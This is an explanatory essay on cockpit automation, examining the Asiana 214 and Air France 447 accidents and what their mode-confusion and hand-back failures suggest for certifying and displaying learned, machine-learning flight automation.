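# What cockpit automation accidents teach about designing machine-learning automation

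## How airliner automation works and what changes when part of it is learned

Cockpit automation steers an aircraft, sets its engine thrust and works out its route. On a modern airliner it does most of the flying between the first minutes after take-off and the last minutes before landing, and much of the crew's work is giving it targets and checking that it meets them. Airline flying grew much safer as this equipment spread, and automation is one of several reasons. But automation also contributed to a small number of accidents. Asiana 214 hit a seawall at San Francisco in 2013 after its speed fell unnoticed. Air France 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. False sensor data played a part in the accidents of Turkish Airlines 1951 at Amsterdam (2009), XL Airways Germany 888T off the French coast (2008) and Qantas 72 (2008), which landed with many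 injured aboard. Lion Air 610 (2018) and Ethiopian 302 (2019) crashed after a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals when the aircraft type entered service.

Every automated function in these accidents followed rules that engineers had written in advance, and none used machine learning. Applying the accidents' lessons to automation that learns its behaviour from data therefore relies on analogy, and judging that analogy takes some knowledge of both kinds of system.

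### The automation on an ordinary approach

Airliner automation consists mainly of four devices. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold a target, such as a heading, an altitude or a path through the air. The flight director makes similar calculations but only draws the result on the pilots' main display, as bars or a cross that a pilot can follow by hand. The autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) sets engine thrust. The flight management computer stores the route and the aircraft's performance data, and uses them to calculate the path and speeds that the other three can follow. The crew can switch the autopilot off and leave the autothrottle on, or the reverse.

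Each device has modes, which are settings that determine what quantity the automation controls and how. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations across the top of the main display, shows which modes are active for thrust, lateral movement and vertical movement. On Boeing aircraft, active modes appear in green. Armed modes, which take over automatically when a certain condition is met, appear in white.

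A twin-engine Boeing is ten miles from the runway at 3,000 feet. Two radio beams lead to the runway. The localizer marks its centreline, and the glide slope marks a descent path of about three degrees. The autopilot is holding a heading and an altitude, and the autothrottle is holding a speed. The pilots press the approach button, and the abbreviations for both beams appear in white. When the aircraft reaches the localizer, that label turns green and the autopilot turns to follow the beam. A little later the same thing happens with the glide slope, and the nose drops. The autopilot then keeps the aircraft on the path by moving the nose up and down, while the autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the speed. At 140 knots the aircraft sinks at roughly 740 feet a minute, so the last 1,000 feet take about 80 seconds. Airlines commonly require a crew to break off the approach if speed, path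 and flap setting are not steady by a fixed height. The pilot disconnects the autopilot a few hundred feet up and lands by hand. The autothrottle brings the engines back to idle just above the runway, using the height from the radio altimeter, which measures distance to the ground by bouncing radio waves off it.

Ten minutes earlier the roles may have been reversed. In a descent from cruise the engines often sit at idle, and the autopilot keeps the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The panel can show the same selected speed in both cases, and the clearest sign of the difference is a few letters on the annunciator. Mode confusion occurs when a crew believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. On the glide slope, a pilot who wrongly believes that the autothrottle is controlling the speed has little reason to monitor it.

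### Stall, trim and control laws

Unguarded speed matters because of the way a wing makes lift. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which is a different thing from the angle between the nose and the horizon. Lift follows the formula

L = ½ρV²S·C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond that value the airflow separates from the upper surface and lift falls away. This is a stall. An aircraft on a steady approach needs lift about equal to its weight, so if V falls, C_L has to rise, and the nose has to come up to raise it. Certification rules put the reference speed for landing at no less than 1.23 times the stall speed. Because lift goes with the square of speed, the wing at that reference speed already uses 1/1.23², or about 66%, of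 the lift coefficient it can reach. An aircraft with a reference speed of 140 knots stalls at about 114.

Suppose that on the approach described above, the engines stay at idle and nobody notices. The autopilot keeps the aircraft on the glide slope by gradually raising the nose. The aircraft looks fine from outside, but its margin to the stall shrinks. Small vanes on the sides of the fuselage measure the angle of attack, and when it nears the critical value, a motor called the stick shaker shakes the control columns. Some other aircraft types use a voice and a warning tone instead. The pilot must then lower the nose and add thrust, although lowering the nose goes against instinct when the ground is close.

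Trim makes the recovery harder. An airliner's horizontal tail has two moving parts, the elevator and the stabilizer. The elevator is a hinged surface along the rear edge, which the pilot moves with the control column. The stabilizer is the whole tailplane, which pivots slowly to take the steady load off the elevator. The autopilot trims the aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer during flight. If the aircraft slows under autopilot control, the autopilot gradually moves the stabilizer toward nose-up, and a pilot who takes over has an aircraft trimmed for slow flight. Full thrust from engines mounted below the wing then pushes the nose up further. A stabilizer far out of position can also overpower anything the pilot does with the elevator. This is why MCAS, which moved the stabilizer, could be so dangerous.

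On the Boeing 737, the pilot's column moves the elevator through cables and hydraulics. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's input into control movement according to a rule called the control law. In an Airbus in normal law, pulling back on the sidestick commands a load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls upward, in multiples of gravity), and the computers choose the elevator movement. They also enforce limits. If a pilot on approach holds the stick fully back, the computers cap the angle of attack short of the stall. When sensors or computers fail, the aircraft drops to a degraded law. In alternate law the stick still commands load factor, so pitch control can feel much the same, but the hard limit on angle of attack is gone and a full pull can stall the wing. In direct law the control surfaces follow the stick. The Boeing 777 and 787 also degrade in steps, but their pilots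 can override the limits by pulling or pushing hard enough.

### From written rules to fitted ones

Everything described so far comes from specifications. For the stick shaker, an engineer writes a requirement such as "run the motor when the measured angle of attack exceeds the threshold for the current flap setting". A programmer writes code for it, and a tester shows that the code meets it. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes this traceability, from documented requirement to tested behaviour, as the foundation of software certification. A functional hazard assessment rates how bad each failure would be, and the strictness of the work depends on that rating. The most demanding grade, level A, applies where a failure could destroy the aircraft.

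Traceability matters so much because testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, or some 114,000 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer can demonstrate that rate by testing any kind of software, so confidence comes largely from knowing why each line of code is there.

A learned component has no such lines. Its engineers choose a general form, usually a neural network, which is a large formula f with adjustable numbers called weights. They collect examples, each an input x paired with the right answer y, and use an optimisation procedure to find weights that make the average error between f(x) and y as small as possible. Then they freeze the weights and install the result. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls this "learned" AI in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial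 Intelligence Safety Assurance*, to separate it from "learning" AI, which goes on adapting in service. The FAA notes that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations do not carry over readily to a system that learned its task. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) came to much the same view in a paper for a September 2026 conference, writing that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it (EASA, 2026).

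Some systems fall between conventional and learned automation. The FAA describes ACAS X, the newest generation of collision-avoidance equipment, as a product of machine learning, with weighted risk models replacing hand-designed scenarios. Its logic comes largely from optimisation against a mathematical model of how aircraft encounter one another, and engineers can look up its output for a given situation in a table. The logic is hard to trace to requirements in the traditional way, but much easier to inspect than a neural network.

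Suppose a camera in the nose replaces the localizer, and a network turns each picture into one number, the distance in metres left or right of the runway centreline. The autopilot steers to bring that number to zero. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA report, uses a runway-alignment system as its worked example and tries to write requirements for "black-box" components whose behaviour may be unpredictable. Suppose engineers trained the imagined network on daylight approaches to dry runways, then tested it on 10,000 more approaches of the same sort and found no large error. They could then claim, with 95% confidence, a large-error rate below about 3 in 10,000. That limit is far above one in a billion, and it holds only for approaches like those in the test.

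Now suppose the aircraft arrives at dusk after rain. Workers have just resurfaced the runway, the new markings are faint, and a wet taxiway beside it is shining. None of the training pictures looked like this. The difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions it meets in use is called distribution shift. The network still produces a number in the same format and at the same rate as on a clear morning. That number may be nearly right, or it may be based on the taxiway instead of the runway. With a localizer receiver, engineers decided beforehand what counts as a usable signal, so when the signal fails that check, a flag appears and the autopilot can drop the mode. For the camera, "usable" would have to mean "similar enough to the training pictures", which nobody can write as a simple specification. Designers can add a second component that estimates the similarity,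 and an EASA study of a neural network for spotting other aircraft includes a section on this kind of monitoring. The estimate is itself statistical, though, so it can fail to detect unfamiliar conditions. Designers can also add a simple verified monitor that takes over near a limit, which is known as run-time assurance.

After the flight, an engineer examines the network to find out what went wrong. She can read every weight, perhaps several million of them, but none corresponds to "runway edge" or to any requirement. Such a system is called opaque because neither its designers nor its users can work out its behaviour from its internal parts. She can add pictures of wet evenings to the training data and retrain the network, but this may change every weight, so she also has to retest it on dry mornings.

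Conventional automation can also meet conditions its makers did not foresee, as it did in the accident aircraft. Because its code was legible, investigators could afterwards find the rule that had produced its behaviour, and the manufacturer could rewrite it. Learned and conventional systems may still feel the same to the crew in the moment, since pilots do not read source code in flight. Consistent with this, the FAA wants regulators to treat problems between people and automation as human-factors problems, not AI problems, unless AI brings risks that other automation lacks. Opacity and distribution shift are the obvious candidates for such risks. Mode confusion already occurs with conventional automation, so lessons from the old accidents should apply most directly there.

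### Learned functions in the cockpit in late 2026

The Merlin Pilot, from the Boston company Merlin Labs, is a fair example of what is now flying. In a demonstration that Muntean describes for CNN in *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, it flew a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop, while a test pilot in the left seat kept his hands off the controls. A language model interpreted radio instructions from a mock air traffic controller, and a synthetic voice answered. The aircraft turned to its new course after the pilot said "Authorize", and later flew the final approach down to touchdown in a slight crosswind. Despite the headline, it is not clear how much of this is learned. AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* mentions machine learning only for the communication system and treats the flight control computer as a separate component. If only the communication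 system is learned, its typical error would be a misunderstood clearance, and the spoken authorisation protects against that only if the pilot was also listening to the radio. In August 2026 Merlin announced that New Zealand's regulator had accepted the testing evidence for both components, which leaves them one stage short of final compliance, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026). In November, Ryan (2026) reported in *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* that a $500,000 demonstration of uncrewed medical evacuation in Morocco is to follow.

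Elsewhere, AI in aircraft is still at the stage of trials and draft rules. In October 2025 AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation, and that the first would probably be a camera system from the firm Daedalean that detects other aircraft. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes a first series of crewed flights in which the German aerospace centre and its partners tested an AI-based assistant in simulated emergencies. (The FAA's roadmap rejects the term "copilot" for AI, which can perform autopilot functions but cannot be responsible for anything.) EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. As of September 2026 it still had to answer the public comments and publish a second proposal fitting the general rules to each branch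 of aviation, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The agency's draft guidance of June 2026 already covers operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). An FAA report of the same month, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still finds uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence. In airliners, AI will probably assist a full crew in the near term. AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft* notes that in EASA's own research, current cockpit designs could not be sufficiently shown to provide an equivalent level of safety for extended flight with a minimum crew.

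## Asiana 214: an autothrottle mode that stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul, struck the seawall short of runway 28L at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The weather was clear, and investigators found no sign of mechanical trouble. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the crew let the speed fall far below target. They were relying on the autothrottle to hold it, but the autothrottle was in a mode that did not control speed.

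The captain flying had 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 of them in the 777 under instruction (Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*). The captain monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer watched from the seat behind them. The airport's glide slope beam was out of service, so the crew had to judge their height from the view ahead and from a row of four lights beside the runway, which show white to an aircraft that is too high and red to one that is too low. The trainee had used a glide slope on every earlier 777 approach in airline service.

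### From a descent command to the seawall

The trouble began with a routine instruction from air traffic control to hold 180 knots until five miles from the runway. The autopilot was in flight level change (FLCH) mode, which controls speed by raising or lowering the nose while the autothrottle sets thrust for a climb or a descent. When the trainee selected a lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, and the descent flattened. Five miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high and flying at 174 knots. When test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later flew the approach from that point in a simulator, they could not stabilize it by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed.

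By then the trainee had moved the autopilot to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, with the autothrottle holding speed. He had also set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing, as is normal practice. A few seconds later, wanting to come down faster, he selected FLCH again. FLCH moves the aircraft toward the selected altitude. It had taken the aircraft down three minutes earlier, but the aircraft was now below the selected altitude, so FLCH began a climb.

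He reacted within about three seconds by disconnecting the autopilot, pulling the thrust levers back to idle and pushing the nose down. On the 777, when a pilot overrides the autothrottle by hand in this mode, it changes to a mode called HOLD. In HOLD the motors that drive the thrust levers have no power, so the levers stayed at idle, where he had left them.

The table follows the NTSB's second-by-second account, which Albright reproduces at length in a case study for pilots. Heights of 1,000 feet and below come from the radio altimeter. A tilde marks a number interpolated between recorded values.

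| Seconds before impact | Height (ft) | Airspeed (kt) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | FLCH engages and the autothrottle begins to add thrust for a climb |
| 81 | 1,500 | 169 | Trainee disconnects the autopilot and overrides the thrust levers |
| 77 | ~1,400 | ~167 | Levers reach idle and the autothrottle changes to HOLD |
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | Crew sets the final target speed, 137 knots |
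| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | Aircraft is 243 ft above the proper path, descending at 1,500 ft a minute |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed is on target, with the engines still at idle |
| 27 | ~345 | 132 | Speed passes the reference speed for landing |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | All four runway lights show red |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | ~109 | Instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
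| 3 | 39 | 103 | Stick shaker operates, with the engines at about 50% |
| 0 | seawall | 106 | Engines have reached 92% |

At 500 feet, the height at which Asiana required an approach to be stable, the airplane was at the correct speed of 137 knots but still slowing. The thrust setting was 24% instead of about 56%, and the descent rate was also wrong. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have broken off the approach there. They continued, as crews do on about 97% of unstable approaches, according to industry figures that the NTSB cited.

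The crew nearly took the autothrottle out of HOLD mode by accident. The autothrottle leaves HOLD if the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, a pilot selects another mode, someone switches off the autothrottle's arming switches, a pilot pushes thrust past its limit, or the autopilot is disconnected and both flight directors are off. Asiana pilots had an informal habit on visual approaches of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor instead switched off the trainee's and left his own on. If both had been off for even a moment, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots.

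### Why nobody noticed

The word HOLD appeared at the top of both pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds. Neither the pilots nor the observer saw the change. The instructor was busy with the flaps, and the trainee had not made the required callout when he selected FLCH. Even a pilot who read the word might have learned little from it, because the same label appeared whether or not speed was under automatic control. The autothrottle had also been in HOLD earlier in the approach, at 6,300 feet, but that was harmless because the autopilot was controlling speed by pitching the nose up or down. Five minutes later, the autopilot was off and the trainee was using the nose to steer toward the runway, so nothing was controlling speed automatically.

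The trainee thought the autothrottle maintained the selected speed whenever it was on. He told investigators that it should have resumed control once he let go of the levers. He also expected the automation to add full thrust if the aircraft got too slow, as it does on the Airbus A320, which he had flown as a captain.

These beliefs shaped where he looked. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports a talk by two of the NTSB's investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox. Bramble estimated that the instructor missed the low speed for about 17 seconds and the trainee for at least 24. He argued that pilots look most often at what they expect to change, and these two had little reason to expect the speed to change. The control column gave a weak cue too. On a 777 the pilot must pull harder on the column as speed drops below the trimmed speed. The trainee had not retrimmed after disconnecting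 the autopilot, so he was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds, and a few more pounds were hard to feel. Albright adds that 777 thrust levers move when the autothrottle moves them, and he suspects that the trainee did not have a hand on them. If he had, he would have felt that they were at idle.

### Why the low-speed protection did not act

The 777 has an automatic defence against low speed, which pilots call autothrottle wake-up. If the autothrottle is armed but not engaged and the speed gets too low, it engages by itself and adds thrust. At the flap setting in use, Boeing set the trigger 8 knots below the landing reference speed, which was 124 knots for this flight. The aircraft slowed through 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the seawall, so a working wake-up would have begun adding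 thrust about nine seconds before that point.

The wake-up function could not work in HOLD, because an autothrottle in HOLD counts as already engaged. A pilot who had disconnected the autothrottle would therefore have had more protection than one who left it connected in HOLD, according to a trade account from Informa Markets. The trainee had seen wake-up demonstrated in the simulator and had been "astonished" by it, according to the same account. The demonstration had not shown him that the function does not work in HOLD.

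Boeing did not want the automation to reverse a pilot's choice to move the levers by hand. "We try not to put in design elements that override the pilot," John Cashman, a retired 777 test pilot, told the NTSB's hearing in December 2013, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. He said the principle had been the same for 31 years across five Boeing types. The principle is reasonable when the pilot knows he has taken over the job of watching the speed, but it fails when he doesn't, and the design included no check on whether he knew.

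Certification pilots had seen the problem before the accident. In 2010 Eugene Arnold, an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777, was flying the new Boeing 787, whose autothrottle logic is essentially the same. He was alarmed to find that the autothrottle let the speed decay in FLCH and HOLD. He thought this "a less-than-desirable feature" and raised it through the FAA's certification chain. EASA accepted that certification did not require a wake-up function, but it called the gap in the function an inconsistency and warned that inconsistent automation had contributed strongly to past accidents. Boeing replied that the autothrottle was already certified and had caused no problems in service. It added a passage to the 787 manual stating that in certain modes the autothrottle "will not wake up even during large deviations from target speed", while the 777 manual kept a shorter note.

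The 777 had "no problems in service" in the sense that no one had died in a crash of the type since it entered service in 1995, but an Asiana ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to hold speed on three occasions. He described this to his students as an "anomaly", and Cox said that the accident pilot was among the students warned. Asiana did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about it. The simulator instructor who had been training Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 told investigators that he had not known of the gap until Boeing updated the manual in 2012. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, asked the head of training at another large 777 operator whether crews knew about it. According to FlightGlobal, the head of training replied, "I don't think it was widely known at all."

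### How the NTSB divided the blame

The NTSB gave four crew failures as the probable cause: the pilots mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, neither pilot monitored the airspeed adequately, and they broke off the approach too late. The contributing factors it listed were the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, Boeing's inadequate description of them, Asiana's training, the instructor's supervision, poor communication between the pilots, and fatigue.

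Asiana wanted the NTSB to give more weight to the aircraft's role in the crash. In its submission, summarised by AIN (2014), the airline argued that inconsistent autothrottle logic had disabled the minimum-speed protection and that the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery. Boeing rejected the finding about its automation, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, told the board meeting that designers trying to compensate for unreliable humans had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types". Sumwalt dissented in part. He thought the trainee's false expectation had set the stage for the crash, and he considered it significant that an FAA test pilot with long 777 experience had shared it.

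The case against the crew is strong. The airspeed was displayed in front of them throughout, and they had several reasons to go around that required no knowledge of the autothrottle. But blaming only this crew means treating the test pilot, the simulator instructor and the ground instructor as unrelated exceptions. When people with so much training make the same wrong prediction, the design or its description is probably part of the cause. I don't take the NTSB's word "contributing" to mean minor.

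Several of the NTSB's recommendations concerned the aircraft as well as the pilots.

### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA, asked for better 777 training, including a simulator demonstration of the cases in which the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection. It also asked for a new kind of alert and a special design review of how the 777 controls airspeed. The review's results were meant to guide manufacturers in making their autoflight systems more intuitive.

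The alert that sounded at 124 feet was designed for cruise, where its purpose was to prevent a stall. At cruise altitude a slow aircraft can dive to regain speed. Near the ground it cannot, and its engines need several seconds to deliver thrust from idle. The energy of an aircraft per unit of weight, expressed as a height, is

h + V²/2g

where h is the height, V the speed and g the acceleration of gravity. At 114 knots the speed term is worth about 575 feet, and at the target of 137 knots it is worth about 830. When the alert sounded, the missing speed was therefore worth about 255 feet of height, and the aircraft had 124 feet left. The NTSB wanted an alert whose threshold takes speed, height and engine response time into account together.

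In January 2018, the FAA assigned an advisory group to work on low-energy alerts. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021) proposed a rule requiring "a timely low energy alert" in any normal landing configuration, whether the autopilot is on or off. The members agreed unanimously. The rule would cover only new designs and major changes to old ones, so it would not apply to the 777s already flying. The group noted that its two earlier reports on low-speed alerts, from 2011 and 2013, had not led to any new operational requirement.

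Mode annunciation on the 777 has caused concern since the accident. The FAA information bulletin *Autopilot Flight Director System* (2022) warned operators of the 777 and 787 that the flight director could remain latched in altitude hold during take-off, and that crews could mismanage the mode display as a result. The FAA did not consider this serious enough for a mandatory order.

### What research found about reading the mode display

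Mode confusion was an old problem by 2013. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists accidents and incidents going back to 1972, when the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 disengaged altitude hold with a light push on the control wheel and flew into the ground near Miami. In 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 crashed at Bangalore after its crew inappropriately used open descent, the Airbus counterpart of an idle descent in FLCH. At Strasbourg in 1992 the crew of another A320 apparently selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

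Gawron also quotes an FAA team that reviewed incident reports in 1996 and found lack of mode awareness in only 6% of them. The team suspected the true figure was higher, because pilots can't report a mode change they never noticed. Experiments don't have this problem, because the researcher knows which mode was active.

In one of the best-known experiments, Nadine Sarter and David Woods put airline pilots through a simulated flight with events chosen to test whether the pilots understood the flight management system and could track what it was doing (*Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II*, 1994). The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but the unusual events exposed gaps in their understanding that could matter when time was short.

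Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens added eye tracking in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). They recorded where twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic flight data such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed mode changes the automation made by itself. Some pilots looked at the new mode label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

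That last result bears most directly on Asiana 214. A brighter label would help a pilot who does not look at it, but would do little for one who looks and misunderstands the word. Training only partly corrects that misunderstanding. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of the pilots did not feel comfortable with their autoflight system until they had flown the line for about three months.

### A mode display for a learned policy

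The 777 autothrottle has five main modes and a few ways to leave HOLD. An instructor can fit all of this on one page, though Asiana's did not. A learned policy, meaning a network that turns current flight data directly into thrust and control commands, has no comparable list of modes and exits to teach.

Engineers might train a network on recordings of real approaches in which pilots who were high and close to the runway nearly always kept the engines at idle and nearly always had speed to spare. The network could learn to command idle whenever the aircraft is high and close, almost regardless of speed, while still adding thrust promptly if the speed dropped in other situations. The effect would be much like HOLD, but there would be no mode change to announce on the display. The response to low speed would fade over a range of heights and distances that nobody had chosen.

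Named modes are useful even though they did not prevent the crash of Asiana 214. A pilot can call out "flight level change" to a colleague, a manual can describe HOLD, and investigators can find the second at which the mode changed. A learned policy would need a substitute for all of this.

One substitute is to display whether the policy is currently controlling speed, and to find that out by testing it continuously. A computer on board can give a copy of the network the present flight data with one change, a speed that is δ knots lower, and see how much more thrust it commands:

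r(δ) = u(V − δ, s) − u(V, s)

Here u is the commanded thrust, V the speed and s all the other inputs. The value of r is positive when the autothrottle is in speed mode and zero when it is in HOLD. The display could show "speed controlled" only while r is large enough to stop a realistic loss of speed. Asiana 214 was losing about a knot a second below 500 feet, and stopping that loss would have taken extra thrust equal to about 5% of the aircraft's weight.

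The method has weaknesses. An aircraft that is 15 knots slower also flies at a higher angle of attack, so changing the speed alone would give the network a combination of inputs that was absent from its training data, and its output might be meaningless. The computer would have to adjust the other inputs to match. The response also changes gradually, so the designers would have to choose the threshold for r themselves.

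A second option is to display the speed expected in 20 or 30 seconds, which the computer can predict by running the network forward with a model of the aircraft. The pilot would not need to know what a mode name implies. But the pilot would still have to look at the display, and the crew missed the trend arrow already on the 777's speed scale. For that reason, a low energy alert of the kind the working group proposed may carry over best to a network. It depends only on speed, height and thrust, so it works the same way whether a pilot, a written rule or a network set the thrust.

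Testing would take two stages. In the first, engineers would start a simulation from many thousands of recorded flight states, let the speed drop, and see whether the policy restored it. The dangerous errors would be cases where the display showed "speed controlled" but the policy did not restore the speed. In the second stage, airline pilots would fly a simulator approach on which the policy stops controlling speed. Some would see only a conventional mode label, while others would see the new display or hear the alert. The pass mark could come from Asiana 214, whose speed took about 24 seconds to fall from the target to 114 knots, the last point at which a go-around would probably have worked. A pilot who had not added thrust by then would fail.

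Each pilot could be tested on the event only once, because a pilot who has seen it will look for it the next time. The experiment would therefore need many pilots. If 20 pilots flew with the new display and all 20 reacted in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A later section covers the wider question of how to measure how well pilots can predict what a learned system will do.

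## Air France 447: control handed back without warning

The automation on Air France 447 disconnected completely, unlike the autothrottle on Asiana 214, which stayed connected while neither it nor the pilots were holding the speed. On 1 June 2009 the flight, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded, without any earlier warning to the pilots. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes 23 seconds later, killing everyone aboard. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders, and France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, described their contents in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

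The captain had left for his rest break about ten minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat was flying. He had 2,936 flight hours, 807 of them in this type of aircraft. The copilot monitoring him had 6,547 hours.

### From the blocked probes to the sea

An airliner measures its airspeed by comparing two pressures. A pitot probe, a small forward-facing tube, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and ports in the fuselage measure the pressure of the surrounding air. When more ice crystals enter a probe than its heater can melt, they pile up inside and lower the measured pressure, which lowers the displayed speed. The blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

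The A330 has three sets of probes and computers that measure airspeed. Its flight control computers normally use the middle one of the three speeds. They discard a speed that differs too much from the other two. If the remaining two then disagree, they discard those as well and switch from normal law to alternate law, which has no hard limit on angle of attack. A drop in measured speed of more than 30 knots within a second has the same effect. On Air France 447, two probes iced up almost together. The checks worked as designed, and the crew lost the autopilot and normal law at the same moment.

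Times in the table are in seconds from the disconnection. The flight recorder did not store the position of the flight director bars, so the BEA used other data to calculate when they were visible and in which mode.

| Seconds | Aircraft and crew | Flight director bars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Autopilot disconnects, control law drops to alternate, and a gust rolls the aircraft about 8° to the right | On, holding cruise altitude |
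| 3 | Autothrust disconnects and thrust stays where it was | Vanish |
| 5–8 | Stall warning sounds twice, for under a second each time | Off |
| 11 | Monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" | Off |
| 12–16 | Nose is about 11° up | On, capturing cruise altitude |
| 18 | Aircraft is climbing at 6,000 ft a minute | Off |
| 21–31 | Monitoring pilot tells his colleague to go down | On, target 6,000 ft a minute up |
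| 31 | Left speed display recovers and shows 223 kt | Vanish |
| 37–38 | Climb continues more slowly | On, target 1,400 ft a minute up |
| 42 | Nose is coming down to about 6° | On again, same target |
| 46 | Stall warning begins to sound continuously; pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up | On |
| 92 | Monitoring pilot takes control and the other takes it straight back | On |
| 97 | Captain returns; aircraft is falling at about 10,000 ft a minute | Off |
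| 263 | Aircraft hits the sea | Off |

The climb used up the speed. An aircraft's energy, expressed as height, is h + V²/2g, where h is altitude and V is true airspeed, which at this altitude is far above the displayed speed. The speed term was roughly 9,900 feet in cruise at Mach 0.8 and roughly 7,400 feet half a minute later, when the left display showed 223 knots. The aircraft had lost speed equivalent to some 2,500 feet of height while climbing about 2,000 feet. The engines could not make up the difference. Thrust had locked at 84% fan speed, when level flight needed 95%, because the crew had slowed slightly for turbulence just before the disconnection. The pilot flying did not restore it until the eighteenth second after the disconnection.

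Margins are also thin at cruise altitude, where the wing was flying only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning. Even so, at 44 seconds the nose was down to about 6 degrees, the angle of attack was under 5 degrees, and descending would still have kept the aircraft flying. Over the next minute the pilot flying mostly held the nose up. The automatic trim followed his inputs and moved the stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed.

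### What the pilots could see

Some of the displays were wrong in a way that could prompt a pilot to climb. The A330-200's static ports measure a slightly high pressure in cruise, and the computers correct for this by an amount that depends on speed. When the measured speed collapsed, the correction shrank, so the displayed altitude dropped by about 300 feet although the aircraft had not descended that far. The vertical speed display showed a descent of about 600 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have pulled up partly to regain the height he appeared to have lost.

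Other cues could suggest that the aircraft was flying too fast. The fault list on the central screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and it did not name the blocked probes as the cause. As the probes cleared, the arrow that predicts speed ten seconds ahead indicated acceleration. The airframe was shaking, which the copilots had learned in training to associate with both stall and overspeed, though on the A330 only an approaching stall causes it. About 50 seconds after the continuous stall warning began, the pilot flying said he had the impression that they had speed. He moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

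No display showed the angle of attack. The monitoring pilot could not easily see what his colleague was doing, because the two sidesticks are small, sit on opposite sides of the cockpit and do not move together. Unlike the 777's column, the stick does not need a harder pull as speed falls in this form of alternate law, so it gave no cue that the aircraft was slowing. With too little thrust, the aircraft can slow into a stall without any input from the pilot.

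The flight director bars were green and central, and appeared to be working normally. The bars disappear when fewer than two sets of air data are valid, but the flight director stays switched on, and they return about a second after two speeds agree again. The autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot presses a button. Soon after the bars came back on Air France 447, they changed from holding altitude to holding a vertical speed. The target of 6,000 feet a minute was close to the aircraft's climb rate a few seconds earlier, so it had apparently been taken from the climb. At first the bars still directed the pilots to lower the nose, because the aircraft was climbing even faster than the target. Just before the continuous stall warning, they directed the pilots to raise it slightly. Neither pilot mentioned the change of mode. The same failure occurred on Asiana 214, but on Air France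 447 the mode changed because a sensor thawed.

Nobody can know whether the pilot followed the flight director bars. The BEA considers it likely that he did in its analysis, but in its recommendations it says only that the commands contradicted the right action and may have troubled the crew.

### Thirteen other crews

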